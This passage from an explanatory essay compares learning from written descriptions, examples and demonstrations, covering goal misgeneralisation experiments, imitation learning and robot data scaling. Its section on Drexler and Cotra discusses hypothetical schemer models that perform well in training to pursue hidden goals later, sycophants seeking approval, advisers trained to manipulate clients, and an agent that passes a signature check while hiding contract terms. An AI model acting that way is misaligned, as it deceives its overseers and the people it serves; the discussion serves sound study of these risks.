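| Broad, leaves 20 rules | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Specific, leaves 2 rules | 3.7 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| Specific, 50% likely to be wrong | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The table gives the values for the ideal learner. A few examples made the doubtful note several times more valuable, as with the removal firm's rates. When the two models used reasoning, they mostly adjusted how much they relied on the note correctly.

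GPT-6 Sol without reasoning is another example of why the count needs to be read together with the error. After two examples, the specific note was worth 13.5 messages to the model, more than to the ideal learner. But the model's error with the note was almost five times the ideal learner's. The count was high only because the model learned very little from sorted messages.

### How far the numbers carry over

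These exchange rates come from small artificial tasks in which the correct use of a description can be calculated. They don't show how many examples an instruction for summarising legal documents is worth, because nobody knows the precision or reliability of an ordinary instruction. Nguyen and colleagues also tested stated reliability on only a few models.

Informal wording changed the results. When a description said that the average was "about" some number, "give or take" 60, Haiku 5.5 often repeated the number, even with reasoning. After four examples, it gave the description a weight of 0.72, while the ideal predictor for the precise version of the sentence would give it 0.20. "Give or take" is vaguer than a standard deviation, so no single weight is correct, but the model seems to have mostly stopped combining the description with the examples.

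The theory also treats a description as either about the right task or unrelated to it, but many bad instructions are right in most respects and wrong in one. A learner that rejects the whole instruction loses the good parts, and one that accepts all of it keeps the mistake. Nguyen and colleagues note that a model of these cases would need a separate reliability for each part of the task.

The general pattern is more likely to carry over than the numbers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a description may have little influence because it contains little information about the task, it could be wrong, the examples already cover its content, or the model doesn't use it. They advise giving examples along with any instruction that may be wrong.

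### Instructions in the training data

So far, the description has been in the prompt or in the format of each input, but developers can also put it in the training data and leave it out of the prompt. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure by reading its instructions during fine-tuning, without seeing it carried out.

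Researchers generated short Python programs that take one whole number and return another, and gave them invented names. A model trained on a program's text then had to work out the program's output from only its name and an input. Models trained on the text alone learned to reproduce the program but almost never learned to work out its output.

The models first had to learn how a program's text relates to its behaviour. In the most successful version, this took two stages:

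1. The model trained on 100 programs together with 30 worked examples of each.
2. It then trained on the text of 100 new programs, with no worked examples.

After both stages, Qwen3-14B gave the right output for the new programs 37% of the time. Either stage alone achieved little or nothing.

To compare program text with worked examples, Cook and colleagues took other copies of the model that had also gone through the first stage and trained them on worked examples of a new program instead of its text. Training on one program's text worked about as well as, or better than, training on up to 100 worked examples.

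The exchange rate does not count the 3,000 worked examples (100 × 30) used in the first stage. Spread over the 100 new programs, they add 30 examples per program. The method saves examples overall only if the model later learns enough new procedures.

It was also less reliable than putting the program in the prompt, in line with Lampinen and Chaudhry's results. A developer whose prompt has room for the program will usually get better results by including it.

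Models learned less from English descriptions of the programs than from the Python text, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest that English may be too wordy or ambiguous, or that the models had learned more about reasoning from code. Introducing the instructions with varied phrases in training also helped a great deal.

### An instruction that covers what the examples left out

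Cook and colleagues' most useful comparison for choosing between instructions and examples involved ciphers that replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Examples on the web mostly use a few popular shifts, such as 13. Cook and colleagues made up new ciphers of this kind and created training examples with a similar imbalance.

After training on these examples, GPT-4o did well on the common shifts and worse on others. When it trained on the program for the cipher instead, its accuracy depended much less on how common a shift was. The program applies equally to every shift, whereas some shifts were rare in the examples.

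Training on both gave the best results. The program made up for the examples' uneven coverage, and the examples seem to have helped the model carry out the steps correctly. More examples with the same popular shifts would not have replaced the program, so the two weren't substitutes, and the program's value can't be stated as a number of examples.

### Turning many examples into a description

When nobody has written a description, a user can put hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt, as Lu and colleagues did for translation. Researchers call this many-shot prompting. But the model has to process all the examples again with every request, unless the system can store the results of processing them.

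A written summary can be a shorter alternative to the examples. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) distilled many-shot prompts into a "cheat sheet", and Nguyen and colleagues cite this as a case where a description can replace many examples.

A summary can also introduce mistakes that the examples didn't contain. In Honovich and colleagues' test, for instance, a model inferred a faulty rule about adding "s" from correct plurals. Keeping a few of the original examples next to the summary in the prompt, especially irregular ones such as "child" and "children", could give the model some evidence of where the summary is wrong.

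## Agents that fit their training examples and pursued another goal

An agent is a system that acts over many steps, such as a program that plays a game or an assistant that books flights. Each action affects what the agent encounters next. An image classifier that mistakes a green field for a sheepdog gets one photograph wrong, but an agent with the wrong goal keeps working towards it, using whatever skills it learned in training.

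Two goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training and to different behaviour afterwards. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals by behaviour alone, so an agent's behaviour fits a goal if the agent does well at the corresponding task, whether or not anything inside the agent represents that goal.

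### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so their layouts vary, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

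This agent learned from the reward by trial and error, without being shown the correct moves, so its examples were training levels rather than input-output pairs.

The agent learned to complete these levels reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies on the way. The reward had been correct in every training level, but getting the coin and going to the far right had always earned the same reward, as when r = 1 in the formula for AmbiBench. More levels of the same kind therefore could not have distinguished the two goals.

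The agent might also have been heading for the wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. "Keep moving right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". A second component of the agent, used in training, estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and a coin made no clear difference to them, so the two components had learned different wrong rules from the same levels.

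When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and a larger share helped further. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, used 100,000 training levels, of which 2% would be 2,000.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and got the same failure. They also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could collect coins placed anywhere, so the agents didn't need examples from every part of the level to learn that the coin mattered.

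The two studies differ on whether the original agent had learned anything about the coin. An agent that ignores coins still runs into some by accident, so both studies also tested with an invisible coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones. Shah and colleagues' agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

### Goals that sometimes disagree in training

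Including some training examples that break the pattern is not always enough to teach the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

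They expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of the keys.

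Sometimes an agent's own success creates a situation it didn't meet in training. In a game Shah and colleagues designed, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

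Shah and colleagues trained one set of agents in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them for 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

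The short episodes contained some evidence of the right goal, since the agent got points for apples and never for shields. But the agent could still score well while preferring shields too strongly, so this evidence wasn't enough to correct that preference.

### A flight assistant that learned from past bookings

Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical assistant that learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, from her past bookings. Each input is a list of available flights, and the output is the flight she chose. The assistant assumes that Alice gives each flight a score based on its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It searches for a scoring formula that would have led to the same choices.

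Alice's formula is −price − 5 × stops, minus 3 for a night flight. The assistant finds price − 5 × stops, plus 2 for a night flight. The two past bookings in the table come from Shah and colleagues' example, and the new choice is an added illustration.

| Flight | Price | Stops | At night? | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First booking: chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
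| First booking: rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First booking: rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking: chosen | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second booking: rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second booking: rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
| New choice | 3 | 0 | no | −3 | 3 |
| New choice | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

Both formulas give the highest score to the flights Alice booked. For the new choice, Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight. Each past list contained only one non-stop flight, so her dislike of stops could explain both bookings. A past choice between two non-stop flights would have revealed more about her other preferences.

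### Sums with nothing left to ask

A language model can make this kind of mistake when it learns from examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as j + o − 6 by asking the user for the value of each letter and then giving the answer. Every example had exactly two unknowns.

Several rules fit these examples. The computer could always ask two questions, ask only for values it doesn't know, or ask for the unknown values but always ask at least one question. Gopher generally asked the right number of questions for sums with one or three unknown values, so it had not learned the first rule. But when the sum was 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. After the user replied that it was 6, Gopher answered 8.

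The prompt also included a written description, according to which the computer could handle sums with "zero or more unknown variables" and would give the answer once it had all the values. This description covered 6 + 2, a case that none of the examples showed, but Gopher still followed the pattern in the examples. One example of a sum without unknown values would have contradicted the rule of always asking a question.

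Models from 2026 would probably handle this sum correctly. The mistake was also a minor one, since it cost the user one unnecessary reply.

### Following a bad guide

Another case involves an agent that different researchers had built to learn by watching others. The agent moves around a simulated landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each time. It gains points for visiting the correct next sphere, loses points for visiting a wrong one, and can see the points it has received.

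In training, the agent sometimes had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow this bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared. It got points only for visiting the right spheres, not for following the bot.

Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed the bot and kept losing points, although it could have responded to the penalties by looking for the right order itself. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

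They also turned the agent's view upside down, which made it get stuck near the edge of the map, where it did nothing coherent. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually score about 0 or 1, while following the bad guide produced large losses, so the agent's skill at getting around obstacles made the result worse.

All the guides in training had been reliable, so the agent had no practice recognising an unreliable one. The networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained only on correct notes had the same trouble with wrong ones.

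### More varied training, and asking the user

More varied training helped in CoinRun and in the game with monsters. The original developers of the agent that follows guides suggested training it with a wider range of partners. But somebody has to think of what should vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, which were always in restaurants. Its developers would have had little reason to include examples from a pandemic.

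Random variation can also produce too few useful examples. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomly generated grid worlds still learned the wrong goal. It also looked at training methods based on regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score.

Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of a hundred, and all levels offer the same reward. An agent that misses the coin in that level but collects it in all the others gets 99% of the possible reward, so correcting the mistake barely improves the average. But its regret on that level is the full value of the coin, so a method that selects levels with high regret will return to that level during training.

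The paper proves, for its formal version of the problem, that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can get close to the best average reward but can't minimise its largest expected regret. In the experiments, existing methods based on regret were more robust than random variation, but they didn't always find an agent that minimises this regret. They also can't help with situations the level generator never produces.

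In *CoinRun*, the agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end, then continued to learn, without rewards, on levels with the coin elsewhere. The paper reports that the agent learned to go for the coin. Developers could use this approach only if they had access to the new situations, but they wouldn't need to supply the correct actions or rewards.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could also keep every rule that fits its examples, act when those rules agree, and ask the user when they don't. The flight assistant would then ask Alice the first time the choice was between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop. Chan and Cotterell's method does much the same with candidate programs.

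Shah and colleagues did not test this proposal. It is harder to carry out with neural networks because nobody can list all the networks that fit a training set. A system that acts only when all its candidates agree may ask too many questions, while one that averages over them depends heavily on its prior.

Remedies for language-model agents also lack good evidence of working over long tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, considers models that score each step of another model's reasoning. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where a model can check individual steps. According to the review, this evidence doesn't show that the scoring models can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions, each of which may look reasonable.

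### Translation as a bounded service

Researchers disagree about what follows for much more capable systems. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system can become extremely good at a task without acquiring wider goals. His main example is translation, where the task ends once the system returns the translated text. Knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology would improve its translations but would not in itself make the system try to influence anything else. If developers also train the system to be efficient, training should favour computation that contributes to the translation.

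Drexler says translation doesn't need a formal definition because the training data, the scoring method and the limits on resources convey the task implicitly. He doesn't consider which other tasks the same data would fit. Khayrallah and Koehn's networks copied sentences instead of translating them, which shows that a few bad pairs can make another task fit well. But this mistake only produced bad text, so Drexler's claim that the system's effects are bounded doesn't require the examples to specify the task exactly.

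It does require the task to end with the output, in training as well as in use. Drexler discusses systems that give advice. Training that rewards an adviser for what its clients achieve also rewards persuading them to accept the advice, possibly by manipulating them. If training instead scores the expected result assuming the client follows the advice, manipulation doesn't raise the score. A translation system would have the same problem if its developers scored it on how many copies of the translated book sold.

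The efficiency part of the argument also works only if developers put real pressure on the system to do nothing beyond the task. Many people now get translations from general-purpose language models, and developers can't remove these models' many other abilities as waste, because users want them. Drexler leaves open how many tasks are as well bounded as translation, and he warns of enormous risks if autonomous corporations used similar knowledge to maximise profit without constraints. By 2023, he thought language models might have made general agents easier to build than he had expected.

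### Training as a search for any program that fits

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) is more worried about what training produces. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes training as a search through possible programs. Each setting of the network's weights is a different program, and the aim is to find one that scores well on the training data. Cotra thinks this is generally more like natural selection than like human learning.

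If the score depends only on what the program does in training, it can't distinguish programs that behave the same way in training for different reasons. Cotra describes three kinds of model that such a search could produce. A "saint" has the goals its developers wanted. A "sycophant" seeks short-term approval, even in ways its developers would object to. A "schemer" has its own goals and performs well in training because this will help it pursue them later.

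The flight assistant illustrates this argument on a small scale, since it found one of many formulas that fit Alice's bookings. But the existence of unintended programs doesn't show that training will find one. The search also has a prior, which may favour the intended program. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result that when training is compatible with two substantially different goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. The result doesn't give a probability for this.

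Cotra's argument therefore holds only if training favours unintended goals, or at least does not strongly favour the intended one, and the model meets situations in which the goals lead to different actions. CoinRun shows that both can happen. The agent learned to go right, apparently because this was easier than learning to look for a coin, and the mistake appeared as soon as the coin was moved.

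The more serious cases need further assumptions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) hypothesises that networks could learn to plan towards internally represented goals that apply across a very broad range of situations. A schemer would also have to understand that it is in training and that bad behaviour could get it changed or shut down. The agents in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues needed nothing like this. "Keep moving right" is a goal only in the sense that it describes what the agent did well, and it has no obvious application outside the game.

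These experiments also give little idea of how common the problem is, because the researchers designed many of them to produce it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how often an agent turns out to have learned the wrong goal when something that was constant in training changes.

Drexler's and Cotra's claims can both be true, since they are mostly about different systems. Gopher's unnecessary question is closer to Drexler's case, because at worst it wasted a reply. The agent that followed the bad guide took actions whose consequences added up, which is closer to Cotra's case.

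The same language model can be used in both ways. If someone asks it to translate a letter, the task ends when it returns the translation. If they give it access to their email and ask it to get a contract translated and signed, it has to deal with other people and may take many steps. Examples of good translations would not show how far it should go to get the signature.

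## Demonstrations for robots and software agents: how many are needed

A person could show a software agent how to get a contract signed by doing it once while a computer records the screen and their actions. Robots can also learn from demonstrations, which record camera images and arm movements instead of screens and clicks.

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*. It treats each moment of a recording as an input-output example, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the output. It then trains a network on these examples, much as developers train an image classifier. At ten actions a second, a one-minute recording of a robot arm gives 600 examples.

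### How small errors build up

An agent's actions change the situations it faces next, so one mistake can lead to another. If a robot arm tips a cup over instead of gripping it, its next action is likely to be worse, because the expert never tipped a cup over and the recordings don't show what to do when that happens.

Suppose an agent makes an unrecoverable error once in every 1,000 steps on average. It completes a 1,000-step task with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so it fails about 63% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it would have to average only one such error in about 19,500 steps.

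An early error also spoils more of the task than a late one. The table shows the average number of spoiled steps at the same error rate, first if the agent never recovers from an error and then if each error spoils five steps.

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one error | Steps spoiled, no recovery | Steps spoiled, recovery in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18% | 18.8 | 1 |
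| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 5 |

If the learner cannot recover from a mistake, doubling the task's length from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, drawing on earlier work by two of them. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because the chance of a first mistake is about Tε and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

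### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") that adds the missing situations to the training data:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner tries the task and gets into new situations, many of them through its own mistakes.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of these situations.
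4. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, the learner has a low error rate ε in the situations it gets into. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most about uTε, which grows in proportion to the task length T as long as u stays small. If a single mistake can ruin the task, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

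One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and each lap gave about 1,000 examples. Training on more of the person's laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five laps of training data and never fell after fifteen.

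In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right up against one, and a learner that copied them often got stuck there. The learner trained with DAgger got stuck too, but the expert then supplied the right buttons to press, and the learner eventually travelled about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in each stage.

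Errors build up less when earlier outputs have little influence on later inputs. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5% in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where the previous letter was only one of many clues.

The method needs an expert who remains available throughout training. This is easy if the expert is a program, but harder for a person, who has to say how they would steer without controlling the steering themselves.

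### When copying is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain copying can do much better than quadratic growth under certain conditions. A simplified version of the argument applies the first section's bound for random examples, treating each whole demonstration as one example.

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the learner picks from a list of candidate rules that includes the expert's. Each rule covers every step of the task. For a 20-bit rule, the bound is again 338 demonstrations. With that many, we can be 95% confident that the learner departs from the expert in at most 5% of runs, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

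If the learner needs a separate 20-bit rule for each of 1,000 steps, the rules together take 20,000 bits, and the bound rises to about 277,000 demonstrations. Task length therefore matters much less when the same rule applies at every step.

When every step can add to the penalty, a departure from the expert's behavior can add more in a longer run, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the run's length, not its square. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these conditions, questioning the expert during training can't improve on copying in general. If the expert sometimes chooses at random between actions, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs needed no more demonstrations.

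This argument assumes that the expert's rule is among the candidates. That probably wasn't true in the kart game, where further laps by the expert were useless. The kart's controller could only steer by a weighted sum of the colours in a small image, which probably can't reproduce a human driver's steering. Foster and colleagues also think that asking the expert does help in practice, in ways that current theory doesn't capture well.

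### One task in new surroundings

For a task in one fixed setting, around a hundred demonstrations is a plausible number. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) used 100 each for picking up, placing and pushing objects to fine-tune π0.5, a general robot model already trained on many other tasks. None of the demonstrations included collisions or displaced objects, so they didn't show the robot how to recover from either.

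A robot that has to work in unfamiliar places needs more varied demonstrations. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how much variety it needs, using over 40,000 demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers. In the main experiments, the robot had to pour water into a mug or put a computer mouse on its mat. The researchers varied the number of places, the number of objects and the number of demonstrations for each, then tested the robot in new places, with new objects, or both.

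Adding places and objects kept improving the results, while repeating the task in the same place soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 combinations of place and object, 800 with 16, and 1,600 with 32, which is 50 demonstrations per combination. Once there were 16 places, using several objects in each made almost no difference, so the researchers recommend using as many places as possible, with one object in each.

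They then used 32 combinations with 50 demonstrations each for two more tasks, and tested all four tasks in eight new places, with two new objects in each place.

| Task | Success in new places |
|---|---|
| Pour water | 85.0% |
| Place a mouse | 92.5% |
| Fold a towel | 87.5% |
| Unplug a charger | 90.0% |

Four people collected the data for the last two tasks in one afternoon. Testers scored each attempt step by step, and the average score for placing a mouse was 0.93 out of 1. Reaching 0.99 would take far longer, since the researchers' formula predicts that it would require 1,191 combinations, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per combination. They haven't tested this prediction.

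The robot also depended on a vision network pretrained on other pictures. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03, so 1,600 demonstrations are enough only with that pretraining.

Each of these robots could do one task. Demonstrations of pouring don't teach a robot to handle towels, and the researchers estimated that a robot able to take on new tasks would need data from thousands of tasks.

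### Many tasks

Developers usually measure the training data for models that perform many tasks in hours. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) puts the training data for existing models at 1,000 to 10,000 hours or more. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used over 100,000 hours of movements recorded with hand-held grippers, and *RoboJEPA* (2026) mentions a model, Dyna-2, trained on more than a million hours of human and robot video.

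Even very large datasets don't yet make robots reliable on unfamiliar tasks. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested models on such tasks without further training. The success rate was 17.1% for a model trained on 300 hours of data, 27.3% for one trained on 5,000 hours and 44.1% for one trained on 30,000. The increase showed no sign of levelling off, but the models also differed in how much computing went into training them, so the extra data may not explain all of it.

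The same study included a second robot with much less data of its own. Six groups of skills had under two hours of recordings from this robot, and five of them went from no successes with the smallest collection to some successes with the largest. Recordings from the first robot probably helped, since flipping objects reached 20% success with only 1.2 hours of recordings from the second.

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also found that success on 25 tasks kept rising as robot data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *EgoScale* (2026) found the same for 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person recordings of people using their hands. These recordings are easier to collect because they don't require a robot.

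However, more hours don't help on every test. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), 10,000 hours of first-person human recordings raised success on the standard version of a simulated test from 69.5% without them to 80.0%. With a different set-up, success on the standard version stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% from 100 to 50,000 hours. The paper reports larger gains under conditions that differ from training.

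*RoboHarness* (2026) found no positive link between hours of robot training data and how many of 100 objects a robot could pick up. One model trained on a few hours of demonstrations picked up 61, more than several models trained on thousands of hours. General models that take in pictures and text, connected to a robot by suitable software, picked up 68 to 86 with no robot training data. The comparison is rough because each system used its own robot and simulator, and it covers only one skill. Still, it suggests that knowledge from pictures and text can replace many demonstrations for a simple task.

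Variety in the recordings probably matters more than their total length. *RoboGene* (2026) cites findings that more demonstrations of the same task bring diminishing returns, while a wider range of tasks and places helps robots adapt. However, variety does not guarantee precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that a robot can cope well with new settings while its manipulation data still limits its fine movements.

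A model can generalise across robots to some extent without training on any robot data. *RDT2* (2026) trained a model on recordings made with hand-held grippers, then tested it on simple tasks with robots, objects, scenes and instructions that were all new to it. The model could do the tasks, but the paper describes its success rate as "not high".

### One demonstration, then practice

A single demonstration can be enough to tell a general robot model which task to do. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) took simulated tasks at which the model π0.5 always failed. They fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each task, then let it practise while a small extra network learned to correct its movements. The reward depended only on whether the robot had completed the task.

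| Tasks | Before | After one demonstration | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks, simulated | 0% | 33.5% | 91.2% |
| Three kitchen tasks, simulated | 0% | 22.2% | 89.3% |
| Two tasks on a real robot | not reported | 33.5% | 73.5% |

The kitchen average leaves out a fourth task, loading and closing a dishwasher, on which every method scored zero. Each real-robot figure comes from only 15 attempts per task, and the harder task took five to six hours of practice.

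After the one demonstration, the robot usually went to the right objects in the right order but failed to grip or align them. So the demonstration mostly conveyed the task, and the robot learned the skill through practice. Without the demonstration, its success rate stayed at 0% throughout practice, because it never completed the task by chance and so never got a useful reward.

The demonstration still left much of the task unspecified. The trained robot coped well with changed colours and reworded instructions. But when Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects, its average success rate on five of the tasks fell from 88.7% to zero. "Pick up the pot" and "reach for this spot on the table" both fit a demonstration in which the pot is at that spot. The robot may have learned something closer to reaching for the spot, although Kowshik and colleagues suggest that new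 positions can also require movements it hadn't learned.

Gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice made the robot much better at handling objects that had moved by up to 20 centimetres. With no additional demonstrations, the robot gained most of the advantage of a model trained on 50.

### A program from pairs of pictures

Leaving out the movements also asks less of the user. In *Beyond imitation* (2019), Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues at the company Vicarious describe robots that learn from before-and-after pictures. One pair might show coloured shapes scattered on a table and then the red ones stacked on the right. The robot has to infer the idea and apply it to real objects.

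As with FlashFill, the software looks for a program that turns each input into its output. The programs use 24 basic instructions, such as attending to objects of a given colour, moving the hand, and placing an imaginary object. To arrange small circles in a ring, a program places an imaginary large circle and pushes the small ones up to it. A demonstration would give few clues to this goal until nearly all the circles were in place.

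The search tries the most probable programs first. It starts with very simple ideas, learns which instructions tend to follow each other in the programs it has found, and uses those patterns to find longer programs. Neural networks also predict details from the pictures, such as which colour matters. The software learned 526 of 546 ideas when it tried one million programs per idea, which took about ten minutes on one processor core. Without the networks' predictions, it learned only 150. With the predictions and a teacher pointing to relevant places in the picture, it learned 535.

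About five picture pairs were enough for most ideas. One task was to move the yellow triangle to the middle, but in the first two pairs the yellow triangle was also the one nearest the middle. The software found a wrong program with three pairs and the right one after a fourth was added.

The same programs ran on two different robots because only the basic instructions, such as the one that moves the hand, had to be rewritten for each machine. The first robot succeeded in more than 90% of trials, and the second in about 70% because it had a blurry camera, a weaker gripper and imprecise movement. A demonstration recorded on the first robot would have contained movements that might not suit the second.

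Five pairs of pictures were enough because the designers had supplied so much else. They chose the instructions to suit this kind of task, and the software could already recognise objects and predict what happens when they slide and collide. It dealt only with objects sliding on a tabletop, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tried only five of the ideas on the robots. The pictures never show a grip, so they couldn't have taught a robot a new one.

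### Examples of a finished task

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) leaves out the starting picture as well. The user supplies only examples of success, such as readings that describe an open drawer, and the robot learns by practising how to reach that state. The user can make these examples by opening the drawer by hand, without knowing how to do it with the robot's arm. The user also doesn't have to write a reward function.

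The learner trains a classifier to estimate how likely an action is to eventually lead to success. The classifier gives high estimates to the user's examples and low estimates to ordinary situations from the robot's practice. If an ordinary situation leads to one with a higher estimate, its own estimate rises. High estimates therefore spread backwards from the open drawer to the hand on the handle, and then to the hand approaching it. The robot learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates.

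With 200 examples of success per task, the method did better than earlier ones on all seven simulated tasks in the main test. The earlier methods made no progress on some of them, including hammering in a nail. The new method did not do well when it had to learn such tasks from camera images, though it could learn simpler ones that way, such as reaching for an object whose size kept changing.

Two hundred examples are cheap if a person only has to arrange the objects, but the robot still has to do all the practice. The examples are also ambiguous in a way that more of them can't resolve. By Bayes' rule,

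P(success | situation) = P(situation | success) × P(success) / P(situation)

and the examples only provide information about the first term on the right. Suppose 150 of the 200 examples show a toy on a high shelf and 50 show it on a low one. If the user tried both shelves equally often, the high shelf is three times as likely to count as tidy. If the user simply went to the high shelf three times as often because it was at eye level, both are equally good.

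The learner has to assume how often the user visited each situation, and by default it assumes the user did so as often as the robot did in its own practice. A small robot that mostly reaches low shelves would then wrongly rate the high ones as better. Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a more cautious version, which aims to reach many of the successful situations instead of only the easiest.

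An end state also doesn't show what happened along the way. A photograph of a tidy room looks the same whether or not the robot broke a vase and threw the pieces away, so the user would have to specify separately that breaking things isn't allowed.

### Work that lasts for days

In the towel and charger experiments, four people made 3,200 demonstrations in an afternoon. If the afternoon lasted four hours, each person made one about every 18 seconds. A demonstration of preparing a company's annual accounts might take three days, and one person would then need 4,800 working days, or about 20 years, to make 1,600 of them.

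Such recordings would also be harder to learn from. A recording of an accountant's screen shows which figures she changed, but not which ones she checked and left unchanged. Two accountants may do the same job in a different order, so the learner sees different actions in the same situation, and copying has weaker guarantees in that case. An agent that makes an average of one unrecoverable error per 1,000 steps would complete a 10,000-step task about once in 22,000 attempts. The agent therefore has to notice and fix its mistakes, and demonstrations without mistakes don't show how to do this.

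For long tasks on a computer, developers therefore rely more on written instructions and automatic checks than on demonstrations. An instruction can state in a sentence what many recordings would leave unclear, such as which accounts are off limits, and a language model can already interpret most of the words. An automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a total with the ledger, can then provide a reward, so the agent can practise without an expert watching.

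Practice is also easier to arrange on a computer than with a robot. A developer can make thousands of copies of a practice website and restore them after every attempt, whereas a person or machine has to put a robot's blocks back on the table. An agent rewarded only for the final result still has to succeed occasionally to learn anything. Language models often know enough to do this, and a few demonstrations can help when they don't.

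An agent can pass a check while pursuing a goal the developer didn't want, because the check doesn't constrain anything it doesn't measure. If the task is to get a contract signed, a program could confirm that the document is signed, but it would give the same reward whether the agent had explained the terms or hidden them.

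## Chat assistants: sample answers against written principles

A chat assistant mainly has to help with what users ask, turn down some requests and keep a certain manner throughout. A program can't check whether the assistant was right to refuse a request or broke bad news tactfully as easily as it can check whether a contract has a signature. Users can ask for almost anything, so sample answers never cover every case, and written principles leave a lot to interpretation.

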